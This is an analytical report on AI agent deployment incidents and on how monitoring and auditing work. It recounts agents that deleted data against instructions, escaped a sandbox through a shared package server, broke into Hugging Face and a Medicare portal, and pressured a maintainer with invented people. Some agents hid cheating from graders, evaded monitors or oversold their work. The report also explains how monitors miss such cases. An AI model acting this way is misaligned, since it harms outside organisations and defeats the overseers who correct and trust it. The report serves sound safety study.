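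A small release stage is also slow to reveal rare failures, because the rule of three applies to it as well as to tests. The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI notes that the coding tasks it replayed came from its own employees, so they do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

Staging does not make the first failure less serious. OpenAI's long-running model posted its contest entry on GitHub, and although the company quickly withdrew the entry, other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Only a useful training method spread in this case, but the company could not have taken back customer records either if the model had posted them.

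OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, which it rated at its highest level of cyber risk, to pass alignment tests before even its own employees could use it. It then restricted access for an initial period and monitored all work involving tools. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model had problems staying within scope and reporting its work accurately. Outsiders cannot check whether that decision prevented any harm, because there is no public use to compare with the tests.

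A company can also expand an agent's permissions in stages, instead of its group of users. The operations agent could spend its first month proposing commands for an employee to run. It could then make changes that the company can reverse, and only later delete files or email outsiders. This keeps the most serious failures out of the early stages, but it slows repairs and gives employees more work. It also delays some of the evidence, because the company can't observe how the agent responds to deleting the wrong file while the agent can only propose deletions.

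## What went wrong when agents reached real systems?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI agents deleted a company's live database, began emptying a researcher's mailbox and broke into computers unrelated to their tasks. Of the six cases in the table, two (Replit and OpenClaw) happened in ordinary use. In the other four, a developer or testing body was running the agent with some or all of its normal safeguards switched off.

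| Case | Agent's access | Earlier checks | Boundary that failed | Who noticed | Time until they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A customer's live database | About a week of use | An instruction to change nothing | The customer | Soon afterwards |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | A real mailbox, with the right to delete | A small practice inbox | An instruction to ask first | The mailbox's owner | While it was happening |
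| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | A sandbox with a shared software server | Repairs to the server after an earlier break-in | The block on internet access | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's hacking exercises, from January 2026 | Machines with an open internet connection | No careful check of the connection | An internet block that did not exist | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months for three breaches, 7 for a fourth |
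| AISI's hacking exercises, July 2026 | The open internet, on purpose | Earlier models in similar conditions | The unstated limits of the task | AISI's security team | 3 days |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | The internet, for research | The run was itself a test | The portal's access controls | OpenAI | Almost 8 weeks |

### Instructions in place of permissions

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications for its customers. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported publicly that he had told the agent to make no further changes and that it then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but the restore worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

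The other case involved OpenClaw, the software behind the agents Ash and Jarvis. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without waiting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. By her account, the agent had behaved well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the conversation, and the shorter version left out her instruction.

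Both users relied on an instruction in the prompt. The agents had permission to delete throughout, so nothing else prevented deletion when the instructions failed. The instructions seem to have failed for different reasons: Yue's was probably no longer in the agent's context, whereas Lemkin's agent later wrote that it had violated his. That statement is weak evidence, because a model will produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is accurate.

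### The way out of OpenAI's sandbox

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The test sandbox blocked direct internet access, but the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many runs shared a login for that server. Agents working on separate tasks used the server to leave each other notes, and they found flaws in its software that let them reach the internet.

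They then searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, for the answers to their exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to part of the site's production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server during training | One team noticed |
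| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline and closed the known holes |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more internal systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

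The monitoring tools raised alarms, but people misjudged them. The staff who investigated on 27 June already knew that agents were using the server as a message board. On 5 July they found that agents had taken it over, yet the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see why the messages mattered. The repairs closed the known holes, but the agents found another. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which examined the case at OpenAI's request, covered only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore excludes the warnings in May and June.

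Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, the agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the clock and received the reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model.

Impossible tasks added to the pressure. The 898 hacking exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board.

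OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved differently. In preliminary experiments with the harness and instructions it uses for Codex, attempts to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of their earlier rate. An automatic reviewer also flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested it on. But OpenAI ran these experiments after it knew what to look for. The results also give little reassurance about the next test of this kind, because a developer who switches safeguards off to measure a model's full abilities has to rely on the sandbox.

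### Internet access by mistake and by design

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of these runs affected the same organisation, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Claude obtained login details there and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

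According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

The review missed a fourth breach. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search left out some runs with internet access, which it found in August while gathering records for METR. One of these runs, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the agent had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to quit, but a fault in the setup kept the session going. The agent then broke into an outsider's system and read someone's personal information.

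AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

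Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

Across all models, AISI's rate was 8 percent of runs, nearly 2,000 times the 0.004 percent in Anthropic's first review. The difference is weak evidence about which organisation's agents were more dangerous, because all of AISI's runs had open internet access and used the same type of exercise, while Anthropic's first review covered runs in which it believed Claude could have got online.

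In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting on the open internet or deceiving people. This omission probably mattered, because in AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, more explicit wording about internet access prevented nearly all the attacks.

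### Whether the agents knew

A misinformed agent needs accurate information, while an agent that knowingly crosses a limit needs different training or tighter restrictions. "Knowingly" here means only that the agent recognised the limit in its reasoning before acting against it.

Anthropic's models had all received the same false information, but they reacted differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

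- Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them.
- Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the date, 2026, looked staged. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.
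- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first called the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits the records better, since a false belief cannot explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it realized the belief was false. The research model's restraint is encouraging, but it was observed in only one run.

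AISI reports that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. The agent evidently expected people to object, but AISI still cannot say when it understood that the people were real.

The behavior of OpenAI's agents was harder to excuse. The models involved in the Hugging Face case sometimes tampered with their own outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders, and they stated this explicitly in their reasoning.

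### How long the breaches stayed hidden

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent visited the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, during an internal test involving questions about medical spending. The portal gives researchers access to aggregated data. When it refused some of the agent's requests, the agent bypassed the blocks and read non-public files. The information included internal file names and aggregate health statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

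The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delay:

1. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs.
2. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, about four weeks later, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
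3. The agency opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.
4. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic notified the organisations three days after identifying its first three breaches, although it had far fewer runs to check. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said the investigation would ask why government systems had not detected the breach.

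Hugging Face noticed for itself that an agent had broken in, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by late July had not noticed their break-ins. Lemkin and Yue quickly found out what their agents had deleted, because deletions are easy to see and they were using the agents themselves. When an agent only reads or copies files, nothing goes missing, so a company has to check its records to find the intrusion. Those records may be gone by then. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach more than 30 days after it happened, so a company that deletes detailed logs after 30 days would have had none left from the day of a similar breach.

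Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same incident. Without the Hugging Face breach, the other cases might have gone undiscovered for longer.

### Which checks might have helped

The table below separates the causes and gives the check most likely to have prevented or shortened each case. The choices of check are judgements, because nobody has rerun these cases with the missing check in place.

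| Case | Main causes | Most promising check (judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Excessive permission; an instruction the agent did not follow | Permission limit on the live database |
| OpenClaw inbox | Excessive permission; a lost instruction | Permission to read but not delete, or an end-to-end test on a full-sized inbox |
| Hugging Face | Software flaws and a shared login; agents that exceeded their scope knowingly | A monitor whose alarms stop the run |
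| Anthropic | Misconfigured environment; in one model, carrying on knowingly | Component test of the internet block |
| AISI | Excessive permission; some faulty prompts; possibly a knowing overstep | Permission limit on internet use, with a live monitor |
| Medicare | A weak portal; an agent that worked around refusals | Monitor that follows the whole trajectory |

Misunderstood instructions don't explain most of these cases. Yue's agent probably lost its instruction, Anthropic's models received a false one, and AISI's agents had no instruction about the limits that mattered. Only the Replit agent might have misread what its user wanted, and Lemkin's account suggests it did not.

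A component test would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's breaches. Before the exercises began, a short script could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the environment. The same script would have found no problem with OpenAI's sandbox, because OpenAI had blocked direct access. The agents got out through a server they were supposed to use. To find that route, testers would have had to trace what the server could reach or have a capable agent look for an escape. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly.

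Yue in effect ran an end-to-end test, but on an inbox too small to trigger the failure. OpenAI's training runs in May were also an accidental end-to-end test, since they showed agents using the software server to get online. Further testing would not have helped unless someone had acted on that result.

The case for limiting an agent's permissions is strongest when its task did not require them. Yue's agent could have written its suggestions without being able to delete anything. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but not to create accounts or send messages. A list of approved websites might not have enforced this limit, because many tools come from GitHub, where the agent proposed its malicious code. AISI would have had to allow downloads from GitHub and block posting to it.

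In the Medicare case, a list of approved websites would have helped even less, because the agent had good reason to look up statistics on the portal. A monitor would have had to detect a series of refusals that ended in success. At AISI, staff shut everything down within about an hour of an alert from general security monitoring, but the alert came three days after the agents had started.

All of these checks look better in hindsight than they would have before the incidents. A team would have had to choose them from a long list of possible precautions, and each would have taken time or blocked some legitimate work.

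### What a list of incidents leaves out

Most incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they omit how often agents did the same work without failing. Nobody has published how many times Replit's agent worked on a live database without deleting it, so that case shows only that such a failure can happen. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, which relays a Guardian article, describes nearly 700 reported cases of agents acting against their users' orders and a fivefold increase in reports between October 2025 and March 2026. Reports could have increased that much because five times as many people were using agents, even if the agents behaved no worse.

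Anthropic gives a better basis than most for estimating how often breaches occur. After finding the fourth breach, it searched about 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four known breaches again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about the total number of breaches, but a search that caught only half of them would still find all four known ones about 6 percent of the time. Its designers also knew about those four in advance.

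Many incidents never become public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* includes a Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI appear in the table partly because they searched their records and published the results. A developer with the same agents would have fewer publicly known incidents if it kept no trajectories or never read them.

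The cases also don't show whether broad-access agents fail more often than specialised ones. Agents without database access can't delete databases, so a list of such deletions leaves them out. If broad-access agents caused 90 of 100 known incidents but did 95 percent of all the work, specialised agents would have caused about twice as many incidents for the same amount of work. To compare the two groups, researchers would need counts of ordinary runs, sorted by each agent's permissions, which developers rarely publish.

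## What can monitoring of deployed agents detect?

Monitoring covers an agent's real work, so it can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. How much it reveals depends on what the records contain, what the monitor can detect and how many alarms people have time to check.

### Choices in designing a monitor

A monitor can judge each action separately or judge the whole trajectory. Suppose the operations agent deletes old backups at step 12 to free disk space, and the new backup fails at step 30. Both events are routine, but together they leave the company with no backup of its data. A monitor that checks one command at a time would flag neither. OpenAI added whole-trajectory review because of sequences like this when it paused access to its long-running model. Whole-trajectory review requires more reading. If the monitor rereads the full record at every one of 40 steps, it reads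 820 steps' worth of text instead of 40. For this reason, many systems would review the trajectory at intervals instead.

Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm that a later review could only limit. If the operations agent takes a step every ten seconds, it can take 180 steps during a 30-minute wait for a review, enough for several complete repairs. But advance checks slow every action down, and each mistaken block stops legitimate work. A company could check calls to tools with irreversible effects in advance and review everything else later.

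The monitor can be a set of fixed rules or another language model. A rule such as "no email to addresses outside the company" takes almost no computing power and gives the same result every time, but no simple rule can check whether a database edit fits what an employee asked for. A language model can compare the edit with the request, but it uses more computing power, may judge the same record differently on two occasions, and can be misled by text planted in the material it reviews. If the monitor and the agent are the same model, they may also miss the same problems.

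Finally, a monitor may have access to the agent's reasoning or only to its actions. An agent that opens a password file could be looking for the expired password it was asked to replace, or for a way around a restriction, and its reasoning often shows which. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that reasoning does not always give an accurate picture of a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Reviewers still need the record of actions to establish what the agent did.

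### Why "unusual" is hard to define

Monitoring can flag behaviour that differs from an agent's normal work, without a list of every possible harm. This suits the refund agent because its 4 tools allow only 12 moves from one tool to a different one. A few days of normal traffic would probably include all the legitimate moves, and any new move after that would be worth reviewing.

The operations agent has 3,540 such moves. Suppose 1 percent of the moves it makes are new to the monitor, and that these occur independently. A 40-step run contains 39 moves, so the chance that it includes at least one new move is 1 − 0.99³⁹, and the monitor would flag about 32 percent of ordinary runs.

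Harmful actions can also look normal. The operations agent uses the same command to delete the wrong backup as to delete an old one. A company can instead write rules about results, such as requiring that at least one working backup always exists. These rules are useful for any agent, but they cover only the harms somebody foresaw. For the rest, the monitor has to judge whether the agent's actions fit its task, so developers use language models as monitors.

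### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

The largest published example is OpenAI's monitor of the coding agents its own employees use. These agents can reach some internal systems and read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how the system worked in March:

1. An employee's session with the agent ends.
2. Within 30 minutes, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the full record, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.
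3. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules, and assigns a category and a severity level.
4. People investigate the suspicious cases.

In five months, OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

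In one case, the monitor flagged an agent that received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

OpenAI said its monitoring covered more than 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. With tens of millions of trajectories in total, a gap of 0.1 percent would still leave tens of thousands unmonitored, and agents in custom setups may well have unusual permissions.

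One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). METR's estimate of coverage was lower than OpenAI's, at roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's covered coding agents and METR's may have covered a wider range of work, so a coverage figure should be quoted with the type of traffic it refers to.

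### What zero alerts can prove

The absence of a top-level alert in tens of millions of trajectories does not show that serious misbehaviour is extremely rare, because OpenAI can count only the cases its monitor recognised. By the rule of three, no cases in 20 million sessions would put the rate below about one in 7 million, but an absence of alerts supports that bound only if the monitor missed nothing.

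If a monitor catches each serious case independently with probability *s*, the chance that it misses all *k* cases is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cases would have only a 1 percent chance of missing two out of two, so zero alerts would be good evidence that there was at most one case. A monitor that catches 10 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of missing 28 out of 28, and one that catches 1 percent would have about the same chance of missing all of nearly 300 cases. This chance does not depend on the number of sessions, so monitoring ten times as many would not make up for a poor catch rate.

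OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor misses in real, open-ended work, but it offers two indirect checks. First, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but employee reports mainly cover behaviour that people notice, and a user may not notice an agent reading a file it should not have opened. Second, the monitor caught every case in a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI says the test was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

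The count also depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for its highest severity level. Agents can evade monitors, and *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports two cases among OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI rated neither at its highest severity, so a company that relied only on the top-level count would have missed both.

### How the system has changed

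OpenAI later extended monitoring beyond its employees' coding sessions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face break-in, acknowledges that earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. OpenAI made the new system mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI required it for every use involving tools.

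OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from late October, divides the system into four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains how the first three work:

- Activation probes, small programs that look for patterns in the model's internal activity, give a first warning. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of false alarms.
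- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- An investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the full record and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.

OpenAI also sends on a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag, to estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewing model found 3 serious cases in that sample, the best estimate would be about 60 in all the unflagged activity. If it found none, there could still be as many as about 58. The estimate includes only cases that the later layers recognise, so it cannot reveal the kinds of case that every layer misses.

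The reviewing model checks internal coding traffic directly, without the probes, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up its context. The check at summarisation is well placed because a summary can omit an instruction, as probably happened to the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. An agent can still do damage before a long turn ends, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

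The August rules set a deadline for responding to the most serious alarms. An alarm for a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual burden of proof and might have helped in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the run continue.

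OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face case through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Like OpenAI's earlier replays, this one is weak evidence about unfamiliar failures. A real incident in September, which the monitor flagged within 15 minutes, is better evidence, though it is only one case.

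This monitoring adds computing costs of roughly 20 percent of the model use being monitored. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost.

After the October cases, OpenAI also instructed the automatic reviewer of its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. For every category of work, the company plans to require a written argument that monitoring is adequate, and to shut down work that doesn't meet this requirement.

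### A study of 8,600 real sessions

Researchers outside the large developers can rarely read real agent sessions, so *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, used a public collection of coding sessions and Transluce's own internal sessions, about 8,600 in all.

The public sessions come from the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (2026). Its builders collected them from public code projects whose developers had chosen to log their work with agents using a tool from Entire.io. They warn that these early adopters may not represent other users. The sessions averaged about 59 tool calls each in an early version of *SWE-chat*.

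Transluce looked for "overselling" and "monitor evasion". Overselling means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

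In one severe case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design choices and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned empty replies to all sixteen questions. The agent invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

Claude Fable drafted detailed instructions for recognising each behaviour, and the researchers revised them after checking results on 100 randomly chosen sessions and comparing others with a small hand-labelled set. Claude Opus 5 then labelled the transcripts. Whenever it called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol made the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent and decided whether the verdict should stand. This check removes false alarms but cannot recover severe cases that Claude Opus 5 missed.

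| Behaviour | Public sessions: any case | Public sessions: severe | Transluce's sessions: any case | Transluce's sessions: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce's breakdown shows a rate of around 2 percent for each severe behaviour in the public sessions only, although its summary gives that rate for all 8,600 sessions. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion in the public sessions, almost half the total. Without those cases, the rate of severe evasion would be about 1 percent. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions contained explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review process for agents to evade.

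The judge could also miss problems or flag acceptable behavior. It had only the transcript, not the rest of the code, so it often could not determine how much a skipped test mattered. Omissions were harder to detect than false statements because the judge had to search the whole record to confirm that something never happened. Some users may have been happy for the agent to skip a step. One kept asking for more changes after the agent had repeatedly overridden the project's protections.

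### Why the rates differ from OpenAI's

About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of trajectories is a rate of at most one in 10,000. In public sessions, Transluce found severe monitor evasion at a rate of 190 in 10,000. This difference does not mean that the agents in those sessions behaved 190 times worse.

The two organisations counted different things. Transluce could call a case severe because unreviewed code went live, while OpenAI's top level is meant for behaviour closer to scheming. Overselling might not have triggered any OpenAI alert. OpenAI also has a reason to set a high threshold, because its alerts create work for people, whereas Transluce wanted to measure how common the behaviour was.

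The agents and their work also differed. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for nearly four-fifths of the public sessions in the monitor evasion count, while OpenAI monitored its own employees' coding agents. The setting seems to matter a lot, because Transluce's judge used the same instructions on both of its sources and found almost no severe cases in one of them. Differences in projects, users and models could have contributed to that gap.

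Some of the difference may also come from cases that OpenAI's monitor missed, but it is unclear from these figures how much. Running both monitors on the same sessions would separate differences between monitors from differences between agents. OpenAI could start by running its monitor on the public sessions, which would not require releasing any private data.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions, of which 20 contain severe misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 90 percent of those 20 and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the rest. It will raise 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 2 percent of its alarms will be real.

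In general, if *b* is the share of sessions with severe misbehaviour, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.002 percent for half the alarms to be real.

The same monitor's alarms would be correct far more often in a setting like Transluce's public sessions. If 2 percent of the million sessions were severe, the monitor would raise 18,000 true alarms and 980 false ones, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be correct. A customer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim that most of its alarms are correct unless the customer's agents misbehave about as often as those in the vendor's trial.

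False alarms are more disruptive when the monitor blocks actions before they run. If it stops 0.1 percent of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 4 percent of 40-step runs at least once. Employees whose work is stopped needlessly may ask for the monitor to be switched off.

### How review capacity sets the threshold

Many monitors give each session a suspicion score, and the company chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The table shows how this choice might affect the million sessions if each alarm takes 15 minutes to review. The middle row repeats the example above, and the other figures are invented.

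| Threshold | Severe cases caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 10,000 | 2,505 hours |
| Middle | 18 | 1,000 | 255 hours |
| High | 12 | 100 | 28 hours |

A team with 100 hours can review 400 alarms. At the middle threshold, it would leave more than 600 unreviewed. If it picked alarms at random, it would find about 7 of the severe cases, fewer than the 12 it would find by setting the threshold high and reviewing every alarm. It would do better still by reviewing alarms from the highest score down until its time ran out.

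Using a second model to screen alarms can help people cover more of them in the same hours. If the second model dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the true ones, the 1,018 alarms at the middle threshold would shrink to about 67, of which 17 would be real. People could review all 67 in 17 hours. OpenAI's investigating agent works on this principle. The gain is smaller if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

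Adding reviewers is a poor way to handle common misbehaviour. At a 2 percent misbehaviour rate, the team would need about 4,700 hours to review almost 19,000 alarms, nearly all of them triggered by actual misbehaviour. The company would benefit more from changing the agent's permissions or instructions than from investigating every case.

The alarm threshold also depends on how long reviewers need to check each alarm. An alarm from the refund agent might take two minutes to check against the refund policy, while one from the operations agent could take an hour of reading logs from several systems. With the same number of staff, the operations agent would need a higher threshold, and reviewers would see fewer of its severe cases.

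### What companies can see

Monitoring requires records, and surveys suggest that many companies' records are incomplete. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84 percent said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports these results without naming a sponsor for the survey. The only person it quotes is a vice president of Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches and so benefits from concern about the problem.

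Only a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least popular answer. Without such a definition, a monitor has no clear standard for deciding that an agent has done something it was not allowed to do.

The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents reached data they weren't approved to access at about four in ten organisations. Among developers who use agents, 33 percent said their company had had a breach or security incident linked to non-human accounts with too many permissions. Such accounts include those used by ordinary scripts and services as well as by AI agents. 1Password is developing a product to control agents' credentials.

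Besides their sponsors' interests, both surveys are limited because they report what people believe about their own systems. Companies with poor records may not know about unapproved access, so the true figures could be higher. Respondents may also have blamed agents for problems with other causes. One network administrator in the 1Password survey described an outage caused by an agent using an expired credential. The outage took a long time to trace because the company had almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

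## What does an audit need, and who can carry one out?

A monitor looks for bad behaviour, whereas an auditor has to explain what an agent did and who allowed it. That requires the company to keep records while the agent is working, because a model's later account of its own behaviour is unreliable and a rerun may go differently.

### A deletion that nobody can explain

An employee asks the operations agent to free space on a full disk but says it must keep the March archive, which the finance team still needs. By step 22 the conversation is too long, so the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. At step 31 the agent deletes the March archive.

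The table lists what an auditor would have to reconstruct, and what this company recorded.

| What the auditor needs | What the company has |
|---|---|
| Model and harness versions | Both version numbers |
| Permissions in force | The agent's account could delete any archive |
| Who granted them | The head of IT, in January |
| What the agent read | The request and every tool result, but not the summary |
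| What the agent did | Every command, with the time |
| What changed as a result | The March archive is gone |

At least three explanations fit these records. The summary may have left out the employee's instruction. It may have included the instruction, but the model ignored it. Or the agent may have read an old supplier's note calling the archive obsolete, and the summary may have presented that note as the employee's decision. The log of commands would look the same in each case.

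The right repair depends on the cause. The company could make the harness keep instructions word for word, switch to another model, or label every statement in a summary with its source. Without the summary, the auditor cannot tell which repair is right. Removing the agent's permission to delete archives would prevent a repeat whatever the cause, but the agent may need that permission to free disk space.

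If the company had kept the summary, the auditor could also test whether the agent deleted the archive because the summary left out the instruction. They could restart a copy of the agent from step 22 a hundred times with the instruction in the summary and a hundred times without it. If the agent deleted the archive in 2 runs with the instruction and 60 without, the missing instruction would account for most of the risk. The test works only while the same versions of the model and harness are available.

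### Why an action log misses lost instructions

A plain action log records only tool calls. Between calls, the harness summarises the conversation, so the log doesn't record when a summary drops an instruction. Nine steps later, the log shows only a permitted command from a permitted account.

The loss appears to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which summarising preserved on average only 17 percent of the limits users had set. Copying those limits beforehand and storing them separately preserved most of them.

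Action logs often omit approvals too. Researchers replayed existing agent records through a rule-based monitor and found that the records rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, partly because the records often did not show whether anyone had approved a risky action. Even a recorded approval may not be enough, because an agent that retries a task after a crash can use the same approval twice. The harness therefore also has to count how often the agent has used each approval.

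### Recording every transfer of state

In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia proposed that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the agent's context, its session history, its lasting memory and the outside world. They identified eight such transfers.

| Transfer | What happens | What can go wrong | Main things to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the context | It contains a planted instruction | Source and trust level |
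| Context assembly | Rules, tool descriptions and memories enter the context | No control enforces a written rule | Versions loaded, and the control behind each rule |
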